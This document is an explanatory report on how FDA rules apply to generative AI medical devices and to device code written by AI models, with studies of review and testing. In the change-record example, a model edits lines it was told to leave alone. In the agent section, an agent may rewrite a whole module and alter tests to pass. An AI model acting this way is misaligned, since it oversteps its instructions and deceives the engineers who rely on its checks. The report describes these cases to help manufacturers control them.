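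The FDA's proposed remedy is a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The model's developer would send the FDA confidential information, and a device manufacturer could refer to it in a submission with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the FDA's list of possible contents includes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, results by patient group and commitments to give notice of updates. In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to files on drug ingredients, which let a maker of gel capsules tell the FDA what is in them without telling the drug company that uses them.

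The plan's weakness is that a master file would inform the FDA's reviewer, but the manufacturer could still lack that information when doing its own risk analysis, and it would remain responsible for the device. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. For change control, the commitment to give notice would be the most valuable part, provided that the manufacturer could see and enforce it.

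### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Much of the argument is about who should be responsible for a device's performance after release.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies held responsible for the tools' safety and performance because the companies that make them are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Hospital Association sent its recommendations to the FDA on October 19 (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

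"Technology companies" can mean either the device manufacturer or the supplier of its model. The manufacturer already has the legal duty, so placing duties on the supplier would be the larger change. A narrow duty to keep versions stable and announce changes would address the problem of suppliers replacing a model overnight, without classifying every general-purpose model as a medical device.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) drew on feedback from foundation model providers, device manufacturers, and health systems. It supports the two risk scales but wants objective criteria and worked examples, and it warns against sharp boundaries that would encourage firms to design around the categories. It rejects the word "competency" because it could imply that a system has general, humanlike ability, and it prefers tests of specific tasks. It wants evaluations to identify what remains unknown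 and which safeguards are necessary, and it wants requirements to take postmarket controls into account. This position is compatible with the FDA's proposed trade, but it does not endorse a lighter premarket review for every device.

Patient and consumer advocates lean toward stricter oversight. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots and AI companions need more oversight even if they aren't marketed for health. The same article found support outside the device industry for more monitoring after release, but this does not imply support for requiring less evidence beforehand. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had argued before the 2026 paper that generative AI devices need stricter oversight than current requirements provide. It also wanted manufacturers to disclose how often they expect hallucinations.

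Regulators in other countries face the same problem. At The MedTech Conference in Boston in October 2026, officials from the FDA and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) discussed their efforts to develop frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### Whether the FDA has authorized a generative AI device

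Whether the FDA has authorized a generative AI-enabled device depends on what counts as one. After the August paper came out, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any. Innolitics, however, points to an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared through a 510(k) on December 23, 2025, and describes it as a narrow large language model function under a clinician's supervision.

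Innolitics also describes the UpDoc product as a conversational interface built around a deterministic protocol, meaning fixed rules, which may help explain the conflict. If HHS counts only devices whose medical decisions come from a generative model, the two accounts could both be right. But the FDA defines generative AI by its ability to create content such as text, and software that writes its side of a conversation seems to fit that definition. A manufacturer hoping to use UpDoc's product as a predicate should study the clearance instead of relying on either account.

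Some generative products have reached earlier stages. The FDA has given "breakthrough" designation to tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. This designation offers faster interaction with the agency but no permission to sell. A pilot program called TEMPO lets selected companies collect real-world data without premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone through an AI voice agent, so patients can use a generative AI device that the FDA has not authorized.

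The FDA had not issued draft guidance on generative AI, according to the latest public information. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), published on November 3, still described the agency as planning to develop a policy. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, as it did after the 2019 discussion paper. During that earlier wait, the FDA set precedents through individual decisions, authorizing the first PCCPs as early as 2020. Manufacturers may likewise learn more from the first clearly generative device to pass review than from the discussion paper.

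## How the rules apply to device code written by AI models

A language model can be part of a medical device, and it can also write a device's ordinary code. A programmer might use one to fix a bug in the hospital monitor or to write the monitor's settings screen. The resulting code is AI-written even if a person edits it afterwards, and the finished device may contain no AI.

The FDA does not appear to have issued guidance on AI coding tools in device development or recognized a standard on them. Most of what follows is therefore inferred from general rules, which an FDA reviewer or investigator could read differently.

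The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices comes close to addressing device code written by AI models. It suggests that firms contact the agency early if they use "new and emerging technology" in developing or designing a device, according to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance*. A manufacturer could use that invitation to ask about AI coding tools.

The other statement is a warning letter to the drug maker Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which Eglovitch (2026) reported in April in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*. The firm had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and production records. AGG's *Won't Get Fooled Again* quotes the FDA telling the firm that it had to review such documents for accuracy and compliance. Investigators also found that the firm had skipped process validation. According to Axendia (2026), the firm replied that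 its AI agent had never mentioned the requirement. The letter is based on drug regulations and concerns documents, not code. But the FDA objected to the missing review, not to the use of AI, and it would probably reason the same way about a device.

### Whether it matters who wrote the code

The argument for allowing AI-written code has three premises:

1. The FDA's rules require evidence that the software is safe and does its job.
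2. The rules don't depend on who or what typed the code.
3. A manufacturer can assemble complete evidence for code that an AI model wrote.

If all three are true, a manufacturer may use AI-written code whenever the evidence is complete. The consultancy Innolitics takes this view in *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026), arguing that no code, including human-written code, is compliant in itself because compliance comes from the evidence around it.

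The premise about evidence is true only if "evidence" includes records of how the firm controlled the work. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), a nonbinding guidance that is still mostly current, warns against trying to "test quality into" finished code. Nobody can test every input or every path through a program, so FDA also recommends plans, specifications, coding guidelines and code inspections. A firm that generates 10,000 lines of code in an afternoon and tests them for a month has many test results but few records of how it controlled the work.

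The rules mostly do not depend on who or what writes the code. The manufacturer is responsible for the software whoever develops it, and the FDA has long accepted code from contractors and outside suppliers. But ISO 13485 requires competent staff for work that affects product quality, so a competent person has to direct the model and accept its output. The FDA also recommends independent review, and it wants testers to use different tools from coders. If one model writes both the code and the tests, it may misread a requirement of "above 80" as "80 or above" in both, and the tests will miss the error.

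The premise about complete evidence is the hardest to defend, because the code may contain design decisions that nobody made deliberately. The FDA wants a design specification complete enough that programmers don't have to make ad hoc decisions. A model makes such decisions whenever its instructions leave a gap. Stack Overflow's *Black box AI drift* (2026) argues that coding tools should show these decisions and let people settle them. *When the Code Your AI Wrote Fails a Patient* (2026), by Pradeep, whose company BotGauge AI sells software testing, uses the term "shadow code" for working logic that has no documented rationale and that nobody fully understands.

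Suppose the monitor's specification requires a risk score every minute, calculated from pulse and oxygen readings, but doesn't cover missing oxygen readings. The model writes code that reuses the last reading for up to ten minutes. The tests all supply complete readings, so the code passes. Then a patient's oxygen sensor slips off just as their oxygen starts to fall, and for ten minutes the monitor calculates the score from an old, healthy reading.

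An AI model may write code that meets a requirement but also adds a function that fills in missing readings with old ones. A reviewer who starts from the requirement will find the code and a passing test, but will miss the added function unless they also trace the code back to the design. The FDA recommends checking that every function in the code traces back to the design specification and the risk analysis, and this function traces back to neither. The agency explained in a Federal Register notice, *Medical Devices* (2002), that when programmers add a function the design did not include, the firm needs to update the specification to match. The firm can therefore keep the function if someone decides how long an old reading is safe to use, records why, and tests the function.

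If an engineer asked the model why the code uses ten minutes, it would probably produce a fluent answer, but that answer would be new text, not a record of why the code came out as it did. The manufacturer needs its own reason for accepting ten minutes, not the model's, and can work one out from clinical evidence before release. Human programmers leave the same kind of gap when they change jobs, which is one reason the FDA gives for thorough documentation. AI-written code may have more of these gaps, and no programmer ever knew the missing reasons. The evidence can still be complete if reviewers find decisions like the ten-minute value. How reliably they can do so depends on code review and testing, not on what the rules permit.

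### Computer software assurance

Different requirements apply to the code and to the tool that wrote it. The code becomes part of the device, so it has to meet the design and development clauses of ISO 13485 like any other device code. The coding assistant is not shipped with the device, but the manufacturer may have to validate it as a tool. Biot-Med's *Vibe coding in medical devices*, a vendor's guide, recommends that firms also distinguish both from any AI model inside the product, which needs its own evidence.

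The FDA's current guidance on validating tools is *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). The agency issued it on February 3, 2026, the day after the QMSR took effect, to replace a final version dated September 24, 2025. The new version cites ISO 13485 in place of the old regulation. It covers software that a manufacturer uses in production or in its quality system, including AI tools, and supersedes section 6 of the 2002 guidance. The guidance isn't binding, but the duty to validate this software is.

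Computer software assurance means gathering enough evidence, in proportion to the risk, that a piece of software is fit for its intended use. It has four main steps:

1. Identify the intended use. Email and accounting programs generally don't need validation. Software that automates an inspection or keeps quality records does. A firm can look at each feature separately, so a spreadsheet that only records oven temperatures needs less work than one whose formulas decide whether the oven is working properly.
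2. Assess the risk. A feature has "high process risk" if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety.
3. Choose the assurance activities. For a low-risk feature, an evaluation of the supplier may be enough. Other features may need unscripted testing, in which an experienced tester tries to make the software fail, or scripted tests with expected results written in advance.
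4. Keep a record of the intended use, the risk, the testing, any problems, the conclusion, and who did the work and when. The FDA prefers the software's own logs to screenshots and paper copies.

A human check can lower the risk of a feature. In one of the FDA's examples, software orders materials and delivers them to the production line. The process risk is high if the software also checks the materials before use, but not if a qualified person checks them.

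The FDA's computer software assurance guidance gives no recommendations for verifying or validating device software functions, and the FDA refers manufacturers to its 2002 guidance for those. A firm therefore can't cite computer software assurance to justify testing an AI-written alarm module for an hour and documenting it in half a page. The FDA probably treats production tools differently because their mistakes usually have to get past inspections and other checks before they can hurt anyone, so a firm can rely partly on those checks and test the tools less. A failure in a patient monitor's alarm software may reach the patient directly.

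### Whether a firm has to validate its coding assistant

The QMSR makes Clause 4.1.6 of ISO 13485 binding. According to the text in I3CGlobal's *Validation of Software*, the clause requires manufacturers to validate "computer software used in the quality management system" before first use and, as appropriate, after changes. It does not mention coding tools, so whether it covers them depends on how broadly one reads it.

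Most commentators read the phrase broadly, though their readings are not binding. RAPS's *Quality Management Systems for Drugs and Devices* includes software for design and development. OpenRegulatory, a consultancy, suggests reading the phrase as software "used in developing your product". A 2017 technical report on validating quality-system software, which shares the "medical device software" title with the IEC standards, covers any software used in device design.

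The FDA said in a 2002 notice that automated tools used to create device software "must be validated for their intended use". This interpreted section 820.70(i) of the old Quality System Regulation. The QMSR has since removed that section, but the FDA considers ISO 13485's requirements, taken as a whole, substantially similar to the old ones. The agency has also kept the part of the 2002 guidance that calls for validating software that automates device design.

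A manufacturer could use an example in the 2026 guidance to argue that an AI coding assistant is not subject to quality-system obligations. In the example, a programmer uses a commercial debugger while writing a system to manage corrective actions, and removes all of the debugger's content before the system goes into use. The FDA says the debugger is not subject to these obligations, though it still recommends a light check that the tool works. The manufacturer could argue that a coding assistant is also just a commercial tool on a programmer's computer.

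The comparison to a debugger is weak because the AI assistant's output stays in the finished software, while a debugger leaves nothing there. The programmer in the example is also writing quality-system software, not device software. Manufacturers had hoped for more clarity, but Craven (2025) reported in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* that the agency did not address some of their concerns about validating certain kinds of tools.

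A manufacturer that reviews and tests everything an AI assistant writes may still need to validate the assistant. In 2002, the FDA believed that very few cases would justify checking a tool's output instead of validating the tool. It was responding to an argument about programs for drawing device parts. The agency said that a person could check every detail of every drawing but was unlikely to go to that trouble, and that software can't be fully verified at all. The 2026 guidance is more flexible, since it lets a firm count later checks as a reason to do less work on the tool itself.

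The safest course is to assume that the assistant needs validation and to keep that work proportionate to the risk. The firm might write the intended use as "Drafts code for the monitor. A named engineer reviews every change, and independent tests run before release." It could then give the assistant 30 past tasks with known correct solutions, record the mistakes, and note which of the firm's reviews and tests would have caught them. An assistant that can approve and release its own changes has a different intended use and a much higher risk.

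AI tools that write or run tests deserve more attention than those that only draft code, because a bad testing tool can hide errors that a good test might find. In the part of its 2002 guidance that still applies, the FDA recommends that testing tools be of at least the same quality as the software they help to develop, and that firms keep evidence of the tools' validation.

A vendor may also update the model behind a coding assistant every few weeks. The FDA has pointed out that manufacturers don't have to install every upgrade a vendor offers, but with a cloud service they may have no choice. They should pin the model's version where they can and otherwise repeat a short set of standard tasks after each update.

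### Whether AI-written code is "software of unknown provenance"

IEC 62304 uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for two kinds of software. One is generally available software that wasn't developed for the device, such as an open-source library. The other is existing software that lacks adequate records of its development.

The definition of software of unknown provenance (SOUP) depends on the software's purpose and development records, so AI-written code doesn't automatically meet it, even though nobody can say which training examples led the model to write a particular function. If the firm had the code written for its monitor and kept the requirement, design, review and tests, the code is ordinary device software. If an engineer generated it a year ago and kept only the file, it fits the part of the definition that covers missing records.

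Calling the code SOUP (software of unknown provenance) wouldn't save much work. A manufacturer that uses SOUP in higher-risk software has to specify what it needs from that software and check any published list of known faults. This works well for a library with thousands of users who report bugs, but an AI-written function has no other users and no such list. The manufacturer also has the source code, so it can't use the allowances that the FDA makes for purchased software whose code the vendor keeps secret.

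The libraries in AI-written code are usually software of unknown provenance (SOUP), and a model may add one that nobody chose. Innolitics recommends identifying each library, checking it for known security flaws and replacing any that are insecure or out of date. For a cyber device, the libraries must also appear in the software bill of materials that section 524B requires.

### Turning an AI-written prototype into a device

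Missing records are a particular problem with prototypes. In "vibe coding", a person describes the program they want and accepts the model's code with little or no editing. Innolitics imagines cardiologists who use this method to build a program that looks for early heart failure in wearable ECG recordings. The program works well on their test data, but it has no error handling or documentation and uses several unverified libraries.

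Innolitics advises developers to "wrap" an AI-written prototype instead of rewriting it. The team writes requirements for the program's inputs, outputs and performance, then analyzes the hazards. It builds a layer of conventional software around the algorithm to reject bad data, handle crashes and block results outside the expected range. After cleaning up the libraries, the team tests the whole system and links each requirement to a risk control and a passing test. Innolitics sells this service and advertises guaranteed clearance, so it has a strong financial interest in concluding that the code can stay.

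Innolitics's best argument is historical. The FDA accepts agile methods, which work in short cycles, although many people in the industry once thought it would accept only "waterfall" development, in which a team completes all the requirements before it starts to code. AAMI's *Guidance on the use of AGILE practices* (2023) now covers agile methods for manufacturers. Innolitics lists similar precedents for command-line programs and software containers. These precedents show that the FDA is flexible about how firms organize and deliver software, but not that it accepts code no person has read. Innolitics names no cleared device with AI-written code, though some may well exist, since a public summary need not say how a firm wrote its software.

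The protective layer also can't catch a wrong result that falls within the allowed range. It can block a heart-failure score of 140 on a scale of 0 to 100, but it lets through a score of 20 for a patient who should score 70. Innolitics begins by treating the algorithm as a "black box", which is reasonable for writing requirements, but someone still has to examine its code before release. Innolitics is stricter in its later advice, where it considers generated code finished only when someone has reviewed the changes against acceptance criteria and signed off.

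Pradeep mainly objects that tests based on requirements can't reveal behavior that the requirements don't cover. In Pradeep's example, an AI-written function silently drops any record with an unusual combination of characters, which occurs in 0.01% of real records. A test with 1,000 randomly chosen records has only about a 10% chance of including one, and the firm would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. The danger is real, though human programmers write functions like this too. Pradeep also cites the FDA's January 2025 draft as a sign that the agency is acting on the problem, but the draft covers devices that contain AI models, not code written by AI models.

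Pradeep wants manufacturers to treat AI-generated code as a separate category, with its own review and testing. No FDA rule requires this. Pradeep estimates that AI assistants generate at least 40% of new code in large companies, so the category would soon cover much of a typical product. It would also become harder to tell which code belonged in the category as engineers edited it. The harm a failure could cause is a better guide to how much testing code needs, so an alarm function should get more testing than a settings screen, whether a person or an AI model wrote the code.

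The FDA's 2002 notice partly supports both sides on prototypes. The agency called rapid development valuable for prototyping, but said a firm still has to document the specific design once it is agreed. The cardiologists can therefore keep their code if someone reads it, writes down the decisions in it and justifies each one. This could take longer than a rewrite if the prototype is messy.

### One change record, item by item

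In this example, an engineer asks an AI model to fix the bug that makes the hospital monitor's code treat missing pulse readings as zero when the sensor is detached. "Required" in the table means required by ISO 13485 through the QMSR.

| Item | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | SRS-041: ignore pulse readings while the sensor is detached. Linked to HAZ-03, a wrong score that hides deterioration | Required |
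| Model and version | Name of the coding model; version dated September 8, 2026 | Prudent |
| Instructions given | "Discard pulse readings while the detached flag is set. Change nothing else." | Prudent |
| Code difference | Revision 8f2c: 17 lines changed in one file | Required to identify the change; a line-by-line comparison is the usual way |
| Named reviewer | R. Osei read all 17 lines on October 6 and had not written the instructions | Review of the change is required; an independent reader of the code is prudent |
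| Tests | Six new tests, written from SRS-041 by another engineer, and 212 existing tests: all passed | Required; using another engineer is prudent |
| Approval | M. Lind, October 8, before release 4.3 | Required |

The model's first draft changed 19 lines, including two outside the requested change, although it had been told to change nothing else. Those two lines raised the delay before the "sensor detached" warning from 5 seconds to 30. All 212 existing tests passed because they checked that the warning appeared but not how quickly. Osei found the two lines by asking which requirement each changed line served, and had them removed.

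The approver's name also matters for practical reasons. Pradeep cites an Aikido Security survey in which 53% of organizations blamed the security team when AI-related software failed, 45% blamed the developer, and 42% blamed whoever merged the code. The FDA will hold the manufacturer responsible regardless, but the manufacturer needs to know which employee accepted the change and on what evidence.

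Recording the model's version in each change record helps engineers find affected code if the model is later found to make a recurring error. For example, if the firm discovers that the September version often confuses seconds with milliseconds, an engineer can list all the code that version generated and check its time calculations instead of searching the whole program.

Biot-Med also recommends logging the instructions given to the model. No FDA rule specifically requires this. Instructions sometimes contain design decisions, which should not appear only in the log. If the engineer had written "treat any gap over ten seconds as a detached sensor", the ten-second limit would be a requirement, and the firm would have to put it in the specification.

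Part 11 may also apply to these instruction logs. According to the FDA's 2026 guidance, it generally applies to electronic records that a firm needs as evidence of validation and doesn't apply to routine activity logs not needed for that purpose. A firm that plans to show its instruction logs to an investigator as proof of control should protect them as Part 11 requires.

### An agent that rewrites a whole module

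Now suppose the engineer asks an AI agent to fix the same bug, and it rewrites the entire pulse module, changing 4,000 lines. All 212 tests pass, but Osei can no longer trace every line to a requirement in one day.

The FDA recommends that any change to approved software go through its own "mini life cycle", including an analysis of what else the change could affect. The agency analyzed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those (79%), the defect came from a change made after first release. The figures are old, but they concern software that people had changed deliberately, and probably in much smaller steps than AI models take.

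The firm should treat the rewritten module as new software. It needs to update the detailed design, trace the new functions to requirements and risks, and repeat the tests for the module and everything connected to it. A substantial rewrite also likely needs a new 510(k), whereas the 17-line fix probably didn't. For a simple bug, rejecting the rewrite and asking for a smaller change is usually better. Innolitics suggests preventing the problem by limiting function length, complexity and module size in the specification.

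The firm also has to check whether the agent edited the tests. If it changed 30 of the 212 tests to suit its new code, only the other 182 are evidence that the old behavior is unchanged. A simple precaution is to deny the agent permission to change existing tests.

### Code that the model cannot produce again

An AI model given the same instructions twice may write different code. The QMSR doesn't require a manufacturer to be able to generate the same code again, but the manufacturer must keep the code it reviewed and tested, and be able to show that the released program came from it. The FDA recommends documenting the final compilation, the step that turns source code into a working program, including any warnings and how the team resolved them.

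The answer changes if the firm stores only the specification and has a model generate fresh code for every release. The specification then serves as the source code and the model as the compiler. In its 2002 guidance, the FDA accepted that exhaustive testing of commercial compilers might be impractical, and that a firm could infer their reliability from other evidence, such as independent certification. The 2026 guidance has superseded that passage, and the 2002 reasoning wouldn't apply well to models. A compiler follows fixed rules for a precisely defined language, while a model has to interpret ordinary English and may do so differently each time.

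Each newly generated version is a new design output. Changing one sentence of the specification might change any line of the code, so the firm would have to review and test all of it. Innolitics calls the specification "the source of truth", which is good advice about what the code should do. For change control, the firm still needs to store the exact code and compare each release with the previous one.

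### A device that writes and runs code during use

The hardest case is a device that writes code during a patient's care. Suppose a doctor asks the diagnostic assistant for a drug dose adjusted for kidney function. The assistant writes a short program, runs it, shows the doctor the answer and deletes the program. No engineer reviewed that program, and it did not exist when the FDA cleared the device.

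The more plausible reading of the rules is that a temporary program written by the model is an output of the device, like a sentence or a number. The approved design then consists of the model, its instructions and the limits on what its programs can do, and the manufacturer has to validate that design for the whole range of questions doctors will ask. The rules could also be read to treat every such program as a design change, but clause 7.3.9 would then require the manufacturer to review and approve each one before use, which would make the device impossible to operate legally.

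This argument fails if the assistant saves a program and reuses it for other patients. The device has added to its own software, and the manufacturer has to apply the ordinary rules for changes. A predetermined change control plan is unlikely to help, because it would be difficult to write a specific, verifiable description of programs that nobody has thought of yet.

Temporary programs are also hard to validate because a large test can miss rare errors, as with the nightly tests of a supplier's model. If a team checked 3,000 generated programs and found no errors, as many as one dose in 1,000 could still be wrong.

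For a dose calculation, the manufacturer can avoid most of this risk by writing and testing the formula in advance. The model then only chooses the formula and supplies the patient's values, which the doctor can see and check. If the device must write new code, the manufacturer should run that code in a restricted environment with no network access and only approved libraries, compare the result with an independent calculation where one exists, and show no answer if the two disagree. It should also save each program with its inputs, its result and the model version, so that an investigator can reconstruct how a wrong dose was calculated.

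These precautions are inferences from the general rules on design and risk. The FDA has set no specific requirements for a device that writes its own code, so a manufacturer planning one should discuss it with the agency before settling the design.

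## Whether AI-written code can be adequately reviewed and tested

The case for using AI-written code in medical devices assumes that engineers will find the model's mistakes before release. Researchers have begun to test that assumption, but mostly on business and open-source software, and the few studies of medical software are small.

### What happens to review when output doubles

In June 2025, the technology chief of a business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they join the main program. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. By the end of the study, the company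 labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. AI may not explain the whole increase. When the researchers compared AI users with colleagues who weren't using AI in the same months, they estimated a gain of about 1.5 times.

Human review did not keep up as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

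Even so, the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. That is reassuring about sudden, obvious failures, but a revert rate is weak evidence of safety:

- Developers revert only the faults they notice. The hospital monitor could go on reusing oxygen readings up to ten minutes old until someone investigated a missed alarm.
- Developers can also repair a fault with a new change. He and colleagues found no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, but they couldn't tell which code each fix was for.
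- A steady share of a growing total is a growing number. The company's total volume of changes grew 3.1 times, so a constant revert rate would mean about three times as many reverted changes.
- The rate gives a misspelled button the same weight as a silent alarm.

He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They don't rule out a cost to quality.

Review has declined similarly at other companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no traceable AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted code, and 46% as many on other code, as they had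 written on all code in early 2024. Fewer comments could mean cleaner code, but reviewers may also be reading less carefully.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from AI agents. Only half required extra human review for high-risk changes.

Developers' impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on AI-written code in health informatics, describes a 2025 randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved since, so the slowdown may be out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason for manufacturers not to rely mainly on their engineers' confidence in the code.

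### Security flaws in code that works

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading AI agents on 450 programming tasks based on 150 real security flaws. The instructions explained what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether an attack on it succeeded. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the programs worked. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 25.1% of tasks. For every agent, roughly two-thirds or more of the working programs were vulnerable.

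These results show that functional tests can pass while serious flaws remain. A firm that ran only those tests would have accepted most of the vulnerable code. The results don't show that AI writes less secure code than people do, because every task started from a flaw in existing software, so the original code would have failed the security test too. The researchers also favored difficult cases, and a device manufacturer would normally write security requirements instead of leaving them out.

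The VIBE-HI paper cites a broader 2025 benchmark of more than 100 models, in which 45% of the generated code contained a common type of web security flaw. It also cites a study in which 19.7% of the software packages that models recommended did not exist. An attacker can register one of these invented names and wait for someone to install the package.

### How much AI reviewers find

AI reviewers may not make up for a shortage of human ones. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 changes to open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a known bug. The best systems found about a third of the bugs and just under half of the most severe ones. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by its comments would have overestimated how many bugs it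 caught.

The projects had accepted all 174 changes, so any human reviewers had missed these bugs. An AI reviewer that finds a third of them is useful alongside human review but shouldn't replace it. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, was older than the models Wu and colleagues used, so newer systems may do better.

AI comments can also distract human reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI reviews led expert developers to find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and did not save them time.

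AI reviewers have particular trouble with rules that the code doesn't state. In an experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that ends at the wrong point. When the bugs broke a field's conventions, such as how insurers calculate the premium for part of a year, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. Each experiment used only five functions, but the problem is likely to occur in medicine. For example, code that reuses an oxygen reading for ten minutes looks reasonable to a reviewer, human or AI, who doesn't know how quickly a patient's oxygen can fall.

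### When the code and its tests share a mistake

Suppose a model writes 1,000 functions for a hospital monitor and misreads the requirement for 20 of them. If someone else writes the tests from the requirements and those tests catch 90% of the misreadings, they find 18 and miss 2.

Now suppose the model also writes the tests and repeats its own misreading half the time. For 10 of the faulty functions, the tests expect the wrong behavior, so the functions pass. The tests for the other 10 catch 9. In total, 11 faults remain:

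remaining faults = 20 × [s + (1 − s) × (1 − c)]

Here *s* is the share of misreadings that the tests repeat, and *c* is the share of the others that they catch. With *s* at 0.5, raising *c* from 90% to 99% reduces the remaining faults only from 11 to about 10. Halving *s* with *c* still at 90% reduces them to 6.5. A team whose tests repeat half the misreadings also sees only 9 failures, compared with 18 if its tests repeated none, so it may think its code is better.

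*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) tested five AI models on three sets of programming exercises. When a model wrote tests in the same session as its faulty code, the tests caught about 14% of the faults. When it started a new session with only the task description, they caught 25%. Asking a model that could see the code to reason step by step did not close the gap. Both sets of tests ran at least 95% of the code's lines on average, so a coverage report would not have revealed the difference.

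The researchers removed easily detected faults and kept the hardest one for each exercise, which partly explains the low rates. They also used mostly smaller models. Hiding the code from the model nearly doubled the number of faults it caught, but it still missed three-quarters of them, possibly because the same model can misread a description the same way twice.

### What each remedy proves and misses

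| Remedy | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that someone else writes from the requirements | The code does what that person thinks the requirement means, for the inputs tested | Errors in the requirement and behavior it doesn't mention |
| A second model | Another model found no fault or produced code that gives the same answers | Mistakes that both models make |
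| Static analysis, which examines code without running it | The code contains none of the dangerous patterns that the tool can detect | Clinical errors in otherwise sound code |
| Smaller changes | A reviewer had a realistic chance to read every line | Faults that appear only when changes combine |
| Fault injection | The tests fail when engineers plant particular faults | Types of fault that nobody planted |
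| Machine-checked proof | The code, or a formal model of it, meets its specification for every permitted input | A wrong specification, or a failure outside the proof, such as a broken speaker |

Independent tests address shared error most directly. The tester should write them from the requirements before seeing the code. Konstantinou and colleagues found that a model wrote worse tests when it was shown the code. They did not test whether the same is true of people, but the precaution takes little effort. For clinical functions, someone who knows the patients and the ward should also check the requirement itself.

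A second model helps check code only when its mistakes differ from those of the first. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compares 69 combinations of model, agent software and programming language. Failures clustered in a few types of bug, which recurred even in programs that looked different. Three models could therefore agree on a wrong answer. Using another supplier's model may reduce shared mistakes, but agreement between models is weak evidence that code is correct when the requirement is ambiguous.

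Static analysis takes little enough computing to run on every change. In *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026) combined static analysis with a tool that explores many paths through a program, and had the AI model repair the problems the two tools found. On 5,000 tasks relevant to embedded devices, the share of programs with security defects fell from 49% to 19% for one small model. However, an analyzer cannot identify ten minutes as too long to reuse an oxygen reading.

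The argument for smaller changes is mainly that they take less time to read. If an engineer can carefully read 300 lines an hour, a 17-line fix takes less than four minutes and a 4,000-line rewrite takes more than 13 hours. At the company that He and colleagues studied, however, the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

Fault injection means deliberately adding defects to software to see whether its tests catch them. In *Error Injection in Task-Based Image Quality Pipelines*, Yamamoto (2026) planted six defects in medical imaging software that calculates how well a scanner shows a faint object. Three were real mistakes from the software's development, during which an AI model had drafted early versions of the code and tests. A regression test caught none of the six because it compared the software's output with a stored result from the same faulty code. Checks against artificial images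 with known answers caught five. Checks of mathematical relationships that must always hold caught three, including the one that the known-answer checks missed.

Yamamoto chose both the defects and the checks, so catching six out of six doesn't show how well the method works elsewhere. The hospital monitor's manufacturer could still use both kinds of check. It could run the software on data for an artificial patient whose correct score someone has calculated by hand, and check that the risk score never falls when a patient's oxygen drops from a healthy level and nothing else changes.

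Engineers also need to know that the tests ran. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examines a health care practice's scheduling, payroll and note-taking platform, which AI agents built for an operator with no software training. The operator recreated past failures to check that the tests detected them. Other checks failed silently. Backup monitors confirmed that certain steps had occurred but not that a usable backup existed, and one report left missing checks out of its pass rate. A manufacturer can avoid the reporting problem by recording "212 of 212 planned tests passed" instead of "all tests passed".

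Machine-checked proof gives the strongest assurance, but only about what someone has specified. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), a paper on medical software, explains that a proof covers every valid input, not just the ones tested. It notes that formal analysis of NASA's Deep Space 1 software found five timing faults before launch that developers said testing would have missed. A manufacturer might prove that the monitor issues an alarm command whenever a valid score reaches 80, but the proof wouldn't show that 80 is the right threshold.

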